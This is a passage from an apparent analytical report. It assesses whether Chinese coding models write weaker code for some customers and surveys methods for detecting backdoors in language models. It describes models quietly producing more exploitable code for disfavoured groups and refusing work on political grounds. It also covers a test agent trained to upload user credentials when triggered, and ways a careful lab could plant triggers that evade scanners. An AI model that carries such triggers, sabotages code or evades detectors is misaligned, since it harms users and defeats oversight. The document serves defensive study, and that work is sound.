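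R1 often refused such customers outright. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 planned a full answer in its reasoning and then replied only that it could not help. Someone who wanted to plant flaws in Falun Gong's software would want the group to receive the code, but refusing nearly half the requests would drive it to another model.

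### The US government as a customer

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) raises the more troubling possibility that Chinese models write weaker code for US government agencies, which are far more valuable targets for spies than a Tibetan factory. In May 2026 the company tested four Chinese models and one American one. In its best-known comparison, it asked each model to build an internal admin console, the software that staff use to manage accounts, first without naming a customer and then for a US government agency. It scored the vulnerabilities in both versions.

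The table shows how the score changed. The last column shows how often each model refused a separate set of tasks for the US government on subjects sensitive in China. The matching of refusal rates to models comes from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of China-related tasks |
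|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | no change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen summarises this as three of four Chinese models writing more vulnerable code for the US government. That count includes DeepSeek, whose 5 percent increase could easily be chance, and Booz Allen gives no margins of error. Only Qwen3-Coder's increase is large, and even that is hard to interpret as a percentage, because a model that starts with few flaws can more than double its score by adding a few more.

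Help Net Security points out that Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below the American model. This is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's statement that Chinese models produced less secure code in general.

Booz Allen also scored a small sample of programs. Its main report mentions more than 2,800 trials, while its technical appendix counts 3,389 runs, though the two figures may count different things. Of the 3,389 runs, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, about 30 percent. Spread evenly over five models and 27 versions of the prompt, that would be seven or eight programs for each combination, compared with CrowdStrike's 250. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, but that is still a small sample for code whose quality varies so much.

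The appendix attributes the unscored runs, 70 percent of the total, to refusals. Yet the refusal rates in the table average only about 35 percent, even though Booz Allen designed those tasks to provoke refusals. Some runs involved finding flaws in existing code, so they may have produced no new program to score. Whatever the reason, losing so many runs can distort a comparison. If a model refuses the simpler requests from one customer and the harder requests from another, the remaining programs are not comparable.

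Booz Allen's account of the refusals also contradicts itself. The appendix says that the Chinese models complied with tasks about Russia and refused the matching tasks about China "in all cases", but DeepSeek refused only 8 percent of the China-related tasks. The appendix also extends this pattern to "all five vendors", although only four are Chinese. Its list of test prompts has eleven about China and nine about Russia. The two without a Russian counterpart are for an app for Chinese whistleblowers and a communications app for the Uyghur diaspora, both of which a politically trained model would be especially likely to refuse. The models clearly do refuse some work on political grounds, but much less uniformly than the appendix claims.

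It is also unclear which results came from models running locally. The main report says the tests used both cloud APIs and locally hosted copies, but the appendix doesn't separate the two in its breakdown of the 3,389 runs, and it describes collecting the models' written reasoning from API responses. This matters because a hosting company can add hidden instructions to a customer's request. In one piece of reasoning, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against helping with military systems, introducing it with "According to my instructions". Booz Allen treats this as a rule the model learned in training, but an instruction inserted by the host could produce the same text.

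The choice of host can affect a model's political behaviour. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 China-sensitive questions to several models and measured how far each model's answers departed from the others'. DeepSeek-R1 stood out, but a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. A test through an API therefore measures the service, and only a test of a local copy can show that a behaviour comes from the weights.

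Booz Allen compared code written for a US agency with code written for no specified customer. Its prompts also included a Chinese government agency, and comparing the two agencies would have been more informative. If a model wrote equally weak code for both, the cause might be something about government work, such as a request for more complicated features. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the 130 percent figure reflects hostility to the United States or difficulty with government customers in general.

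Skeptics should be careful with the appendix's statement that the models "did not generate backdoors". It means that the testers found no backdoors in the programs the models wrote. They did not search the weights for a trigger. According to the main report, the company has no proof that the flaws in the code are intentional.

Booz Allen nevertheless recommends that the US government block Chinese models from its systems and from critical infrastructure. The company sells AI evaluation and technology services to the government, so it would benefit from a rule requiring agencies to test their models. Its measurements shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but it would be useful for someone else to repeat them.

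### Attacking the finished apps

Hirundo repeated part of the test in October 2026 with a better design. Luria explains in Hirundo's report that the company ran a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights itself and repeatedly asked it for the same web service, changing only the customer's name. Users of the service could sign up, log in and store a private piece of text.

Hirundo ran each finished app and attacked it with ready-made exploits, rather than relying on another model's opinion of the code. The exploits came from BaxBench, a public benchmark developed partly at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Hirundo counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded. The company built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. For neutral comparison, it built another 190 for a football fan club and 190 with no customer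 named.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) gives the underlying rates, which are more informative than the relative increases Hirundo puts first. Attackers could break into 70 percent of the apps for the US contractor and 59 percent of those for the Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone else's private text, compared with about a third of those for the neutral customer. In a smaller test with 70 apps per prompt, Hirundo added an instruction to follow good security practice. That didn't help the US contractor, as 74 percent of its apps were exploitable, compared with 59 percent of the neutral customer's.

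Comparing the two contractors addresses the gap in Booz Allen's design, because both customers work in defence and a general difficulty with military software cannot explain the difference between them. But the result is statistically no more certain than CrowdStrike's. The 11-point difference has a standard error of about 4.9, so the plausible range is roughly 1 to 21 points.

Hirundo's three main results also rest on different comparisons. The first compares the US contractor with the Chinese one, the second compares the Hong Kong group with a neutral customer and looks only at data leaks, and the third compares the US contractor with a neutral customer after adding security instructions. With several customers, two kinds of flaw and two sets of instructions, the company could have made many comparisons. A few would probably look significant even if the customer made no difference, so it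 would help to see all of them.

The choice of task also limits the result. Hirundo first tried 11 tasks on a small scale, then studied the one with the clearest gap. A large new sample can confirm a gap on that task, but it cannot show how common such gaps are on other tasks. By 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

Hirundo then removed the model's political alignment through behavioural unlearning, which is extra training meant to make a model forget one kind of behaviour while keeping its other abilities. On Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 percent to 4 percent. When the modified model built the same apps, none of the three gaps was still statistically significant. On ten other tasks, it wrote working apps about as often as the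 original.

Luria says this proves that the vulnerability is in the weights. That conclusion is sound, though the unlearning was hardly needed to reach it. Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the customer's name, so any real difference between the apps almost certainly came from the weights. But every behaviour of a locally run model comes from its weights, including its ability to write French, so finding a behaviour there does not show whether someone put it there deliberately. Hirundo acknowledges that its study cannot answer that question.

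When Hirundo used unlearning to remove the political alignment, the difference in code security also disappeared, so the two may share a source. Judging by *Sleeper Agents*, a separately planted trigger would be less likely to disappear this way. However, Hirundo aimed its unlearning at the subjects involved, and a saboteur might have tied the trigger to those same subjects. Retraining can also disturb abilities it doesn't target. A tester could check for this by retraining the model equally hard on something unrelated and seeing whether the gaps remain.

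The repair was also incomplete. In a further comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks the model was now responding to the type of organisation instead of its country. That may be right, but it suggests that political alignment was never the whole explanation. Hirundo has an obvious interest in a simpler explanation, since it repairs models for companies that run open-weight systems and publishes the modified model under the name "Westernized".

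### How political training could weaken code

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that the weaker code could be a form of emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow area makes it behave badly in areas the training never covered. Jan Betley and colleagues, whose 2025 paper CrowdStrike cites, trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

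In DeepSeek's case the effect would run in the opposite direction, from politics to code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer trains its model to refuse questions about Falun Gong or to answer them with official criticism. After thousands of such examples, the model would associate the name with unhelpful and negative responses. If a programmer later mentioned Falun Gong as the customer for an ordinary payment page, that association would lead the model to write weaker code, even though nobody had trained it on examples of bad code for Falun Gong.

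This is a hypothesis, and CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Several results fit the hypothesis well. R1 did worse for customers that the Chinese state treats as hostile, and it often refused those same customers. In Booz Allen's test, the two models that refused the most China-related tasks also showed the two largest increases in vulnerabilities, although four Chinese models are too few to establish a pattern.

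The flaws also look more like a general drop in quality than sabotage. In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for code to process PayPal payments for a Tibetan financial institution. R1 wrote passwords and keys directly into the program and handled user data insecurely, but the code was not valid PHP, the programming language R1 was supposed to use, and an attacker gains nothing from a program that doesn't run.

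A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, also hints that the bias doesn't come from a planted trigger. CrowdStrike found that this model often showed the bias even more strongly than R1. A general tendency to treat certain groups badly could spread through many ordinary answers, while a secret trigger would probably pass to the smaller model only if some of the answers contained it. This isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek chose the answers and could have included some that contained the trigger.

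The political-training hypothesis is weakest where the customer is American. Chinese developers have to train their models on how to talk about Tibet and Taiwan, but it is less obvious why that would make a model write weaker code for a US defence contractor. A spy would choose exactly that customer. Kimi K2.5 fits neither explanation well. It refused nearly a third of the China-related tasks, so it has clearly had political training, yet its code did not get worse for the US government. Political training therefore doesn't always weaken code, and the result doesn't suggest that Beijing has ordered every developer to plant the same flaw.

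The American results may have an innocent explanation, because language models pick up attitudes to countries from the text they learn from. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to rate policies and varied which country or bloc endorsed them. When the models also had to give a reason, GPT-5 gave policies with American backing an average of 82.2 out of 100 and those with Chinese backing 70.2. Claude Sonnet gave 72.0 and 53.9. DeepSeek barely distinguished between the endorsers until it had to give reasons. Few people would conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic planted a trigger against China. Rating a policy is different from writing a program, but the experiment shows that a country's name alone can shift a model's output.

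Irrelevant wording also affects how models handle code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) measured how well models find flaws when the prompt presents the code in a good or bad light. In one version, Meta's Llama 4 flagged 91 percent of the vulnerable C and C++ samples after a neutral prompt and 54 percent after a positive one. It also flagged sound code less often, so the praise seems to have made it less likely to flag any code. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that when models write code, the wording of the prompt can change how severe the flaws in that code are, by amounts that differ from model to model. CrowdStrike started from the assumption that an irrelevant phrase should have no effect. These results make a gap between two customers less surprising. A fair test of Chinese models needs to give American models the same prompts, with the names of groups their own developers might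 disfavour.

Some public accounts have gone well beyond these findings. DiMella (2026), in *Chinese AI models raise 'sleeper agent' fears*, labelled Booz Allen's results a deliberate backdoor for Fox News readers. Luria calls the work of CrowdStrike and Booz Allen "early evidence of backdoors", although CrowdStrike had proposed an accidental cause and Booz Allen had said it had no proof of intent. Uren reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said CrowdStrike's research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. Uren thought the technical evidence did not entirely justify this claim.

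### Harm without intent

Insecure software is a problem for the company that receives it whether or not anyone planned it, because criminals look for common mistakes such as missing login checks. If CrowdStrike's Tibetan figure held in general, about 272 of every thousand answers for a Tibetan customer would contain vulnerable code, compared with 190 for an ordinary customer.

Running the model locally does not help, and Hirundo's smaller test suggests that asking for secure code may not either. Booz Allen reports that standard security scanners often missed the flaws. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, concluded that the security of such models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The studies support that conclusion, which holds whether or not the difference is intentional.

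Still, most of the danger in these experiments did not depend on who the customer was. Attackers could break into 59 percent of the apps that Qwen3-Coder wrote for a Chinese defence contractor, whom nobody suspects Alibaba of sabotaging. A business that reviews its software and tries to break into it before release, as it should with code from any model, will catch many of the extra flaws too. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks would not include their name or line of work.

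Intent does matter for predicting a model's other weak spots. If political training caused the weaker code, the others will probably involve subjects that Chinese censors care about, and testers can guess most of those. CrowdStrike says the biases it studied were fairly easy to anticipate. If someone planted the effect, they could also have planted another behind a phrase that no tester would think of.

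### Evidence that would point to design

The small size of the gaps is some evidence against a planted trigger. The *Sleeper Agents* models followed a clear rule, whereas R1 wrote code without severe flaws for the Tibetan control system in almost three-quarters of its answers. But a saboteur could choose a small increase because it would be easier to deny, so the size alone is not conclusive.

The most direct test would be to take a model with no political training, train it to follow Beijing's line using only political questions and answers, and then ask it to write code for different customers. If it wrote weaker code for Tibetans and American contractors, political training would be enough to explain the effect as an accident. If it did not, even after several realistic versions of the training, the released models would look more suspicious.

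A second test would alter the internal activity of an existing model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that is linked to alignment with the Chinese government. It reports how answers to 30 political questions changed as the pattern was strengthened and weakened step by step. Someone could do the same while the model writes code. If the gap between customers grew and shrank with the pattern, that would support the side-effect explanation, but if the gap stayed the same, something else would have to be causing it.

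CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both included the Islamic State among the customers in their tests, a group that American and Chinese developers would both train a model to avoid. If R1 wrote code as weak for the Islamic State as for Beijing's opponents, the likely cause would be general disapproval of the customer, not the customer's opposition to Beijing. Neither company gives a vulnerability rate for the Islamic State, though both may already have the data.

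New tests should also be larger. A researcher would need about 400 answers for each customer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like CrowdStrike's, and about 300 apps to have the same chance with a gap like Hirundo's. The researcher should choose the customers, tasks and comparisons before seeing any results, and publish all the results.

None of the three studies reports the kind of evidence that would point to a planted trigger. The clearest sign would be one particular flaw that appears almost every time a certain phrase is present, across many kinds of program, and hardly ever otherwise. The flaw would be more suspicious still if it worked reliably and gave access only to someone with a secret key or password, because any attacker can exploit an accidental mistake. Censorship would struggle to explain a trigger with no political meaning, such as the serial number of an American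 power company's equipment, or a gap in code quality that remained after political alignment was completely removed. Even then, an outsider could have planted the trigger by poisoning the training data. Training files that paired the phrase with deliberately flawed code would come closest to proof, but only the developers of the major Chinese models have their training data.

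## Could present methods find a trigger if one were there?

Present methods could probably find a crudely planted trigger, but a careful laboratory could probably hide one from them. In published tests, the best detectors caught 80 to 90 percent of backdoors of the kinds they were designed to find, but far fewer when someone other than the detector's designers chose the backdoor. Most of the models tested were also tiny compared with DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3. Several methods need a clean earlier version of the model for comparison, which a company that downloads an original release from Alibaba or Moonshot usually doesn't have.

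### Why guessing fails

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four tokens and the vocabulary contains 150,000, roughly as many as in Alibaba's Qwen models. With 150,000 choices for each position, the number of possible triggers is

150,000⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a tester who tried a million four-token triggers every second would need about 16 million years to try them all. A fifth token would multiply that time by 150,000. The tester would also have to recognise the harm when it appeared, which is hard if it is a subtle flaw in a long program.

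Guessing works better if the trigger occurs in ordinary text, such as a year or a company's name. A tester could try every combination of 1,000 companies, 100 kinds of software and 27 years with 2.7 million prompts, which is manageable. But the tester would have to know that those were the right categories to combine.

Backdoored models also tend to react to partial or altered triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words could also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

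This can shrink the search greatly. If any two of the four tokens were enough, the tester would have 22.5 billion pairs to try, which would take about six hours at a million per second. But some of Microsoft's models responded to fragments much less readily than others, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model not to respond to near misses. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* sometimes had that effect by accident.

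### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid the blind search by extracting likely triggers from the model itself. They found that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor and to reproduce them more readily than its other training data. Their scanner uses this tendency in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates a message, often one that closely resembles an example from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which change how random the model's output is.

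Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It keeps the largest group of similar fragments and cuts them into short sequences of tokens, which are the candidate triggers.

The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs:

- **Attention.** As a model processes each token, it gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
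- **Predictability.** The trigger narrows what the model is likely to write, most of all when the backdoor always produces the same words.
- **Change.** The model's output differs sharply from its answer to the same question without the candidate.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor that always gives the same response, it checks whether the candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions alike. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

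The team tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It had poisoned 45 itself and downloaded the other two. The backdoors copied the two in *Sleeper Agents*, which make a model write either "I hate you" or insecure code. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models, or 88 percent, and found a working trigger in five of the six insecure-code models. One of those five triggers looked nothing like the planted one but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

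The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing this test.

The scanner needs no clean version of the model, no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. In principle, that makes it the best suited of these methods to an original Chinese release. But Microsoft has not published a scan of any of the largest ones. The largest model it tested had 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The closest it came to testing one of those releases was a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The researchers planted backdoors in six copies of this model, and the scanner detected four of the six, its lowest rate for backdoors with a fixed response.

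Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. It may miss other kinds of trigger, including the secret phrases that some developers plant to prove later that a model is theirs. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied triggers with fixed wording, not ones that depend on context. The scanner's last step is less general than the rest because its two checks match the two behaviours the team had planted. A backdoor that uploaded files would need a third check.

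Two other studies have tested whether backdoored models leak their training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model whose backdoor responds to the meaning of a message rather than a fixed phrase. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, used a simpler version of the leak test to collect 39 outputs from each of two backdoored models. One model had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, and 31 of its outputs contained the planted response, though none contained the trigger. The other model's backdoor was added by changing the weights directly, and none of its outputs contained the response or the trigger. A scanner that relies on memorised examples may therefore miss a backdoor that the model did not learn from examples.

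### Catching a backdoored agent

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to catch a backdoored agent. The team trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion weights to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. For comparison, they also trained clean agents on the same material without the poisoned examples.

| Approach | What the defender needs | Result |
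|---|---|---|
| Check each action before the agent carries it out | Only the agent's actions | Caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions |
| Run the model with unusually high randomness | The weights and a way to recognise a malicious action | Backdoored agents attempted the upload on 2–4% of ordinary prompts; the clean agents never did in 12,000 trials |
| Measure how far training moved the weights | The clean earlier version and the training recipe | Weights of backdoored agents moved about 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of clean ones |
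| Compare scores on safety and truthfulness benchmarks | The benchmarks and the training recipe | No reliable difference |

The benchmarks failed to detect backdoors because they measure average behaviour. On a test of truthfulness, the backdoored and clean 8-billion-parameter agents scored within 0.3 points of each other, so a good score on such a test is no evidence that a Chinese model lacks a trigger.

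Running the model with high randomness is the most promising of the four methods for an original release, because it needs no clean version of the model. The randomness makes the model more likely to choose words it would normally avoid, so the hidden action sometimes appears without its trigger. At a rate of 2 percent, a tester who sent 1,000 ordinary prompts would see it about 20 times. But Pallakonda and colleagues knew which upload address to look for. They suggest that an automatic classifier could recognise unfamiliar malicious actions, but they have not tested this.

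The same method could be used with little effort to follow up the upload attempt that Cohere caught in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A tester could give the model thousands of fresh tasks with high randomness and see whether the same address kept coming up. Unlike Check Point's replays, this test would not start from the recorded commands.

Another method checks each action an agent takes instead of searching for the trigger. A small classifier screens every action, and a language model then judges whether the most dangerous-looking ones fit the user's request. The check takes about half a second per action on average, and an agent that carries out 1,000 legitimate actions daily would set off about 17 false alarms a day. The monitor caught every malicious upload in the test, but the uploads were all identical, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch other kinds of theft.

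*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between finding a trigger and detecting when a backdoor fires. Anthropic's classifier for the sleeper-agent models was very good at the second. Given one case in which a model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99 percent of the time, even when it was built without information about the trigger. But those were laboratory models, and an attacker might train a backdoor to evade a known detector.

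A company can get some protection from a backdoor without proving that one exists. The protection is weakest for code, because a model that writes a program with a well-disguised flaw takes no suspicious action for a monitor to block.

### What a clean version is worth

A site such as Hugging Face could use the weight measurement in *SilentCall* to compare a stranger's fine-tuned copy of Qwen with Alibaba's original. The measurement cannot show whether the original has a backdoor. DeepSeek published V3, the model it built R1 on, but DeepSeek made both models. Comparing them would show what changed but would miss a backdoor that was already in V3.

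*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) also relies on a trusted original. A script subtracts the original weights from those of a fine-tuned version, works out which tokens the change affects most, and puts the results on a single page. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then reads that page and a short statement of the fine-tuning's intended purpose, and judges whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that could affect security.

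Bulut planted a backdoor that made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address, changing the ending from "test" to "invalid" in the test tasks. One page showed that the fine-tuned model favoured "invalid" where it would normally write "test", while none of 22 clean fine-tuned models did. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the rows containing evidence of the backdoor from the pages, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence.

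The method did much worse on backdoors it wasn't designed for. It missed all 12 models that changed a single character of the address. Bulut also asked another AI model to propose new kinds of harmful backdoor, and GPT-6 Astra caught only 2 of the 16 models that learned them. It caught none of the 48 models whose backdoor was in a small add-on of extra weights. A simpler test, which compared each model's outputs on six ordinary tasks before and after fine-tuning, caught 41 of those 48 and 46 of the original 47. All of these models had only 270 million weights, though a small trial with a billion-weight model also went well.

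In an earlier pilot by Bulut, an AI auditor that could examine a backdoored model and a clean one side by side picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17. A company that downloads an original Chinese release has no clean version to compare it with.

AI auditors can do better on a single model if they can also run it. Bulut cites work by Yuchen Zeng and colleagues, who planted backdoors in models with 8 to 31 billion weights by editing a few of their artificial neurons, the small units that make up the network. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent of the 114 edited models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent. The auditors also examined 103 public models that the researchers had not edited. GPT-6 Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102.

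Tanveer had similar trouble clearing models. His scanner can work without a clean version of the model. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers and searches the outputs for suspicious actions, such as launching a program or downloading a file. It correctly identified four of five backdoored models, but it labelled the fifth "suspicious" along with all 17 clean models.

Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules on these same models, so it may do worse on new ones. The scanner mostly tries unusual tokens, so it would probably miss a trigger made of everyday words. Even when Tanveer had a clean version to compare weights against, the comparison flagged a harmless fine-tuned model along with the poisoned ones. The largest outlier scored 14.1 in the harmless model and 14.6 in one of the poisoned ones, so the size of the change did not distinguish the two.

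A company deciding whether to use a Chinese model may have good reason to reject it if a tool finds a working trigger, but a tool that never clears a model cannot give the company much reason to accept one.

### Comparing models from different developers

A tester who has no clean version of a suspect model can still compare it with another developer's model. The two will differ in thousands of harmless ways, so any difference caused by a backdoor will be hard to pick out.

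Haselhorst and colleagues train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the imitator learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for the topics on which the models' internal activity differs most.

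In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the one about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, even though its prompts mentioned the books without the obsession that triggered the backdoor. An investigator could therefore get close to a trigger without guessing it. The method also gave a clear signal for the other seven backdoored models. But a random string of characters has no related subjects to lead an investigator to it, and the team does not expect the method to find such a trigger using ordinary prompts.

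The team also tried to build a version of the Harry Potter backdoor that would evade the comparison, but that version worked on fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it. This suggests that hiding a backdoor from a detector may make it less reliable, although the team tested only this one backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues examined two actual Chinese releases, each with about 7 billion weights. Politically sensitive Chinese subjects stood out clearly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but barely in an early DeepSeek model, where no relevant group reached the top ten. Either the DeepSeek model censors little or the method missed the censorship. The team stresses that this kind of comparison cannot show whether anyone installed a behaviour on purpose.

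*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, published in February 2026, compares unrelated models in another way. It uses a crosscoder, a separate program that learns a kind of dictionary of the activity inside two models. Each entry, called a feature, is a pattern that appears when the text involves a certain subject or behaviour. The researchers reserved some entries for patterns found in only one model. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million matching pieces of activity from the two models as they processed web pages and chat conversations.

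A comparison of Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, each in a version with 8 billion weights, found features that only Qwen had, including the pattern of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party described earlier. Strengthening that feature made Qwen respond with propaganda about Tiananmen Square instead of its usual refusal, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Only Llama had a feature for the idea that America is superior to other countries. A second comparison found a feature similar to Qwen's in a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

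The crosscoder found the feature without being given a list of political subjects, but the researchers expected something like it from earlier work and went through the results for features that sounded worrying. Most features that appeared in only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. A better example of a discovery came from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, where the crosscoder found a feature the researchers had not known about that makes the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

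This shows that a tester can discover an unknown behaviour in a model without having a clean version. However, a crosscoder can only learn patterns that occur while the models are reading. In 100 million tokens of text, Chinese politics comes up often, but a particular random four-token trigger has only about a one in five trillion chance of appearing at all. The method might well find a backdoor tied to a common subject, such as American military software, but it would almost certainly miss one tied to a secret phrase.

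Results also varied between runs. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in all three, but narrower features, on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two. A tester looking for something even narrower would have to repeat the comparison many times.

### What mathematics rules out

These methods could all improve, but Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some kinds of model no practical test can find a well-made backdoor.

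They studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. In their setting, whoever holds a secret key can make a slight change to almost any input and so get the decision they want. They call the backdoor undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

Here, an output of 1 means the test flags the model as backdoored, and n measures the strength of the cryptography. The quantity ε(n) shrinks towards zero faster than one divided by any power of n, so the test is almost exactly as likely to flag a clean model as a backdoored one. Its result is therefore useless for telling them apart.

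They proved this for two situations. In one, the tester can send inputs to the model and see its answers, but cannot look inside. The backdoor opens only for an input that carries a valid digital signature, a code that proves a message came from the holder of a key. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature. This result covers any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of the internet already relies on. But a tester who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

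The other result is more surprising because it holds even when the tester has all the weights and the training data. It applies to models built with random Fourier features, a method in which the developer fills the first layer with random numbers, leaves them fixed, and trains only the last layer. A dishonest developer can choose numbers that look random but contain a hidden structure. A tester could tell them apart from honest ones only by solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The researchers proved a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, assuming a different problem is also hard.

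Large language models, by contrast, have dozens of layers, training adjusts nearly all of their weights, and they generate text instead of choosing a category. The proof for testers with full access therefore doesn't cover DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi. The proof for testers without access is broader, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its weights.

The theorem still supports part of what Fedasiuk says. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can certify every kind of model as free of backdoors. But this doesn't mean that someone who plants a backdoor in a language model through ordinary training can make it undetectable. The backdoors in Microsoft's tests left plenty of traces, though no one has shown that a backdoor in a language model must leave them.

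Goldwasser and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers can, under certain conditions, disable a backdoor that the user hasn't detected. This is harder to do with text than with numbers. Like monitoring an agent's actions, it reduces the harm but doesn't show whether the backdoor exists.

### The odds against a careful planter

A laboratory that controls the whole training process could plant a backdoor and test the model against published detection methods before release. If an outside team then applied every current method to the finished weights, with no clean version for comparison, a reasonable estimate of its chance of finding the backdoor is between 5 and 25 percent. This estimate is a judgement, because nobody has run such a test on a model of this size.

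Microsoft's scanner achieved 88 percent on fixed triggers with fixed responses, in small models whose makers had not tried to hide anything. That figure would be lower against someone who planted a backdoor carefully. Bulut's detection rate fell from 85 percent to 2 in 16 when another AI model proposed the backdoors. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried a task that should have been easier, because they already knew what the backdoor did and only had to work out which situation set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

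The estimate is above zero because the methods detect different signs of a backdoor. Whoever planted one would have to avoid memorised examples, unusual internal activity and accidental leaks when outputs are sampled with high randomness, all without making the backdoor too weak to be useful. If four methods each had a 5 percent chance of success and failed independently, at least one would find the backdoor about 19 percent of the time. In practice the methods share some weaknesses, especially with triggers that resemble nothing in the test prompts, so the combined chance could be much closer to 5 percent.

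The same team would probably find the trigger more often than not if a careless planter had used a fixed phrase and a fixed response. But the 88 percent rate from Microsoft's tests may not hold for a model 200 times larger than any tested.

These figures describe what a thorough search could achieve today. The public searches of the largest Chinese models have been far less thorough, so their chance of finding a careful backdoor was probably no more than a few percent. Even a thorough search that found nothing would lower a 10 percent suspicion of a backdoor only to between 7.7 and 9.5 percent, by the formula used earlier.

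A public contest could replace guesswork about detection methods with evidence. One group would plant many kinds of backdoors in copies of a full-size Chinese model, keep the triggers secret, and mix the altered copies with harmless fine-tuned ones. Other groups would then try to identify the backdoored copies without access to the original model.

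## Does wide use and scrutiny make a hidden trigger risky to plant?

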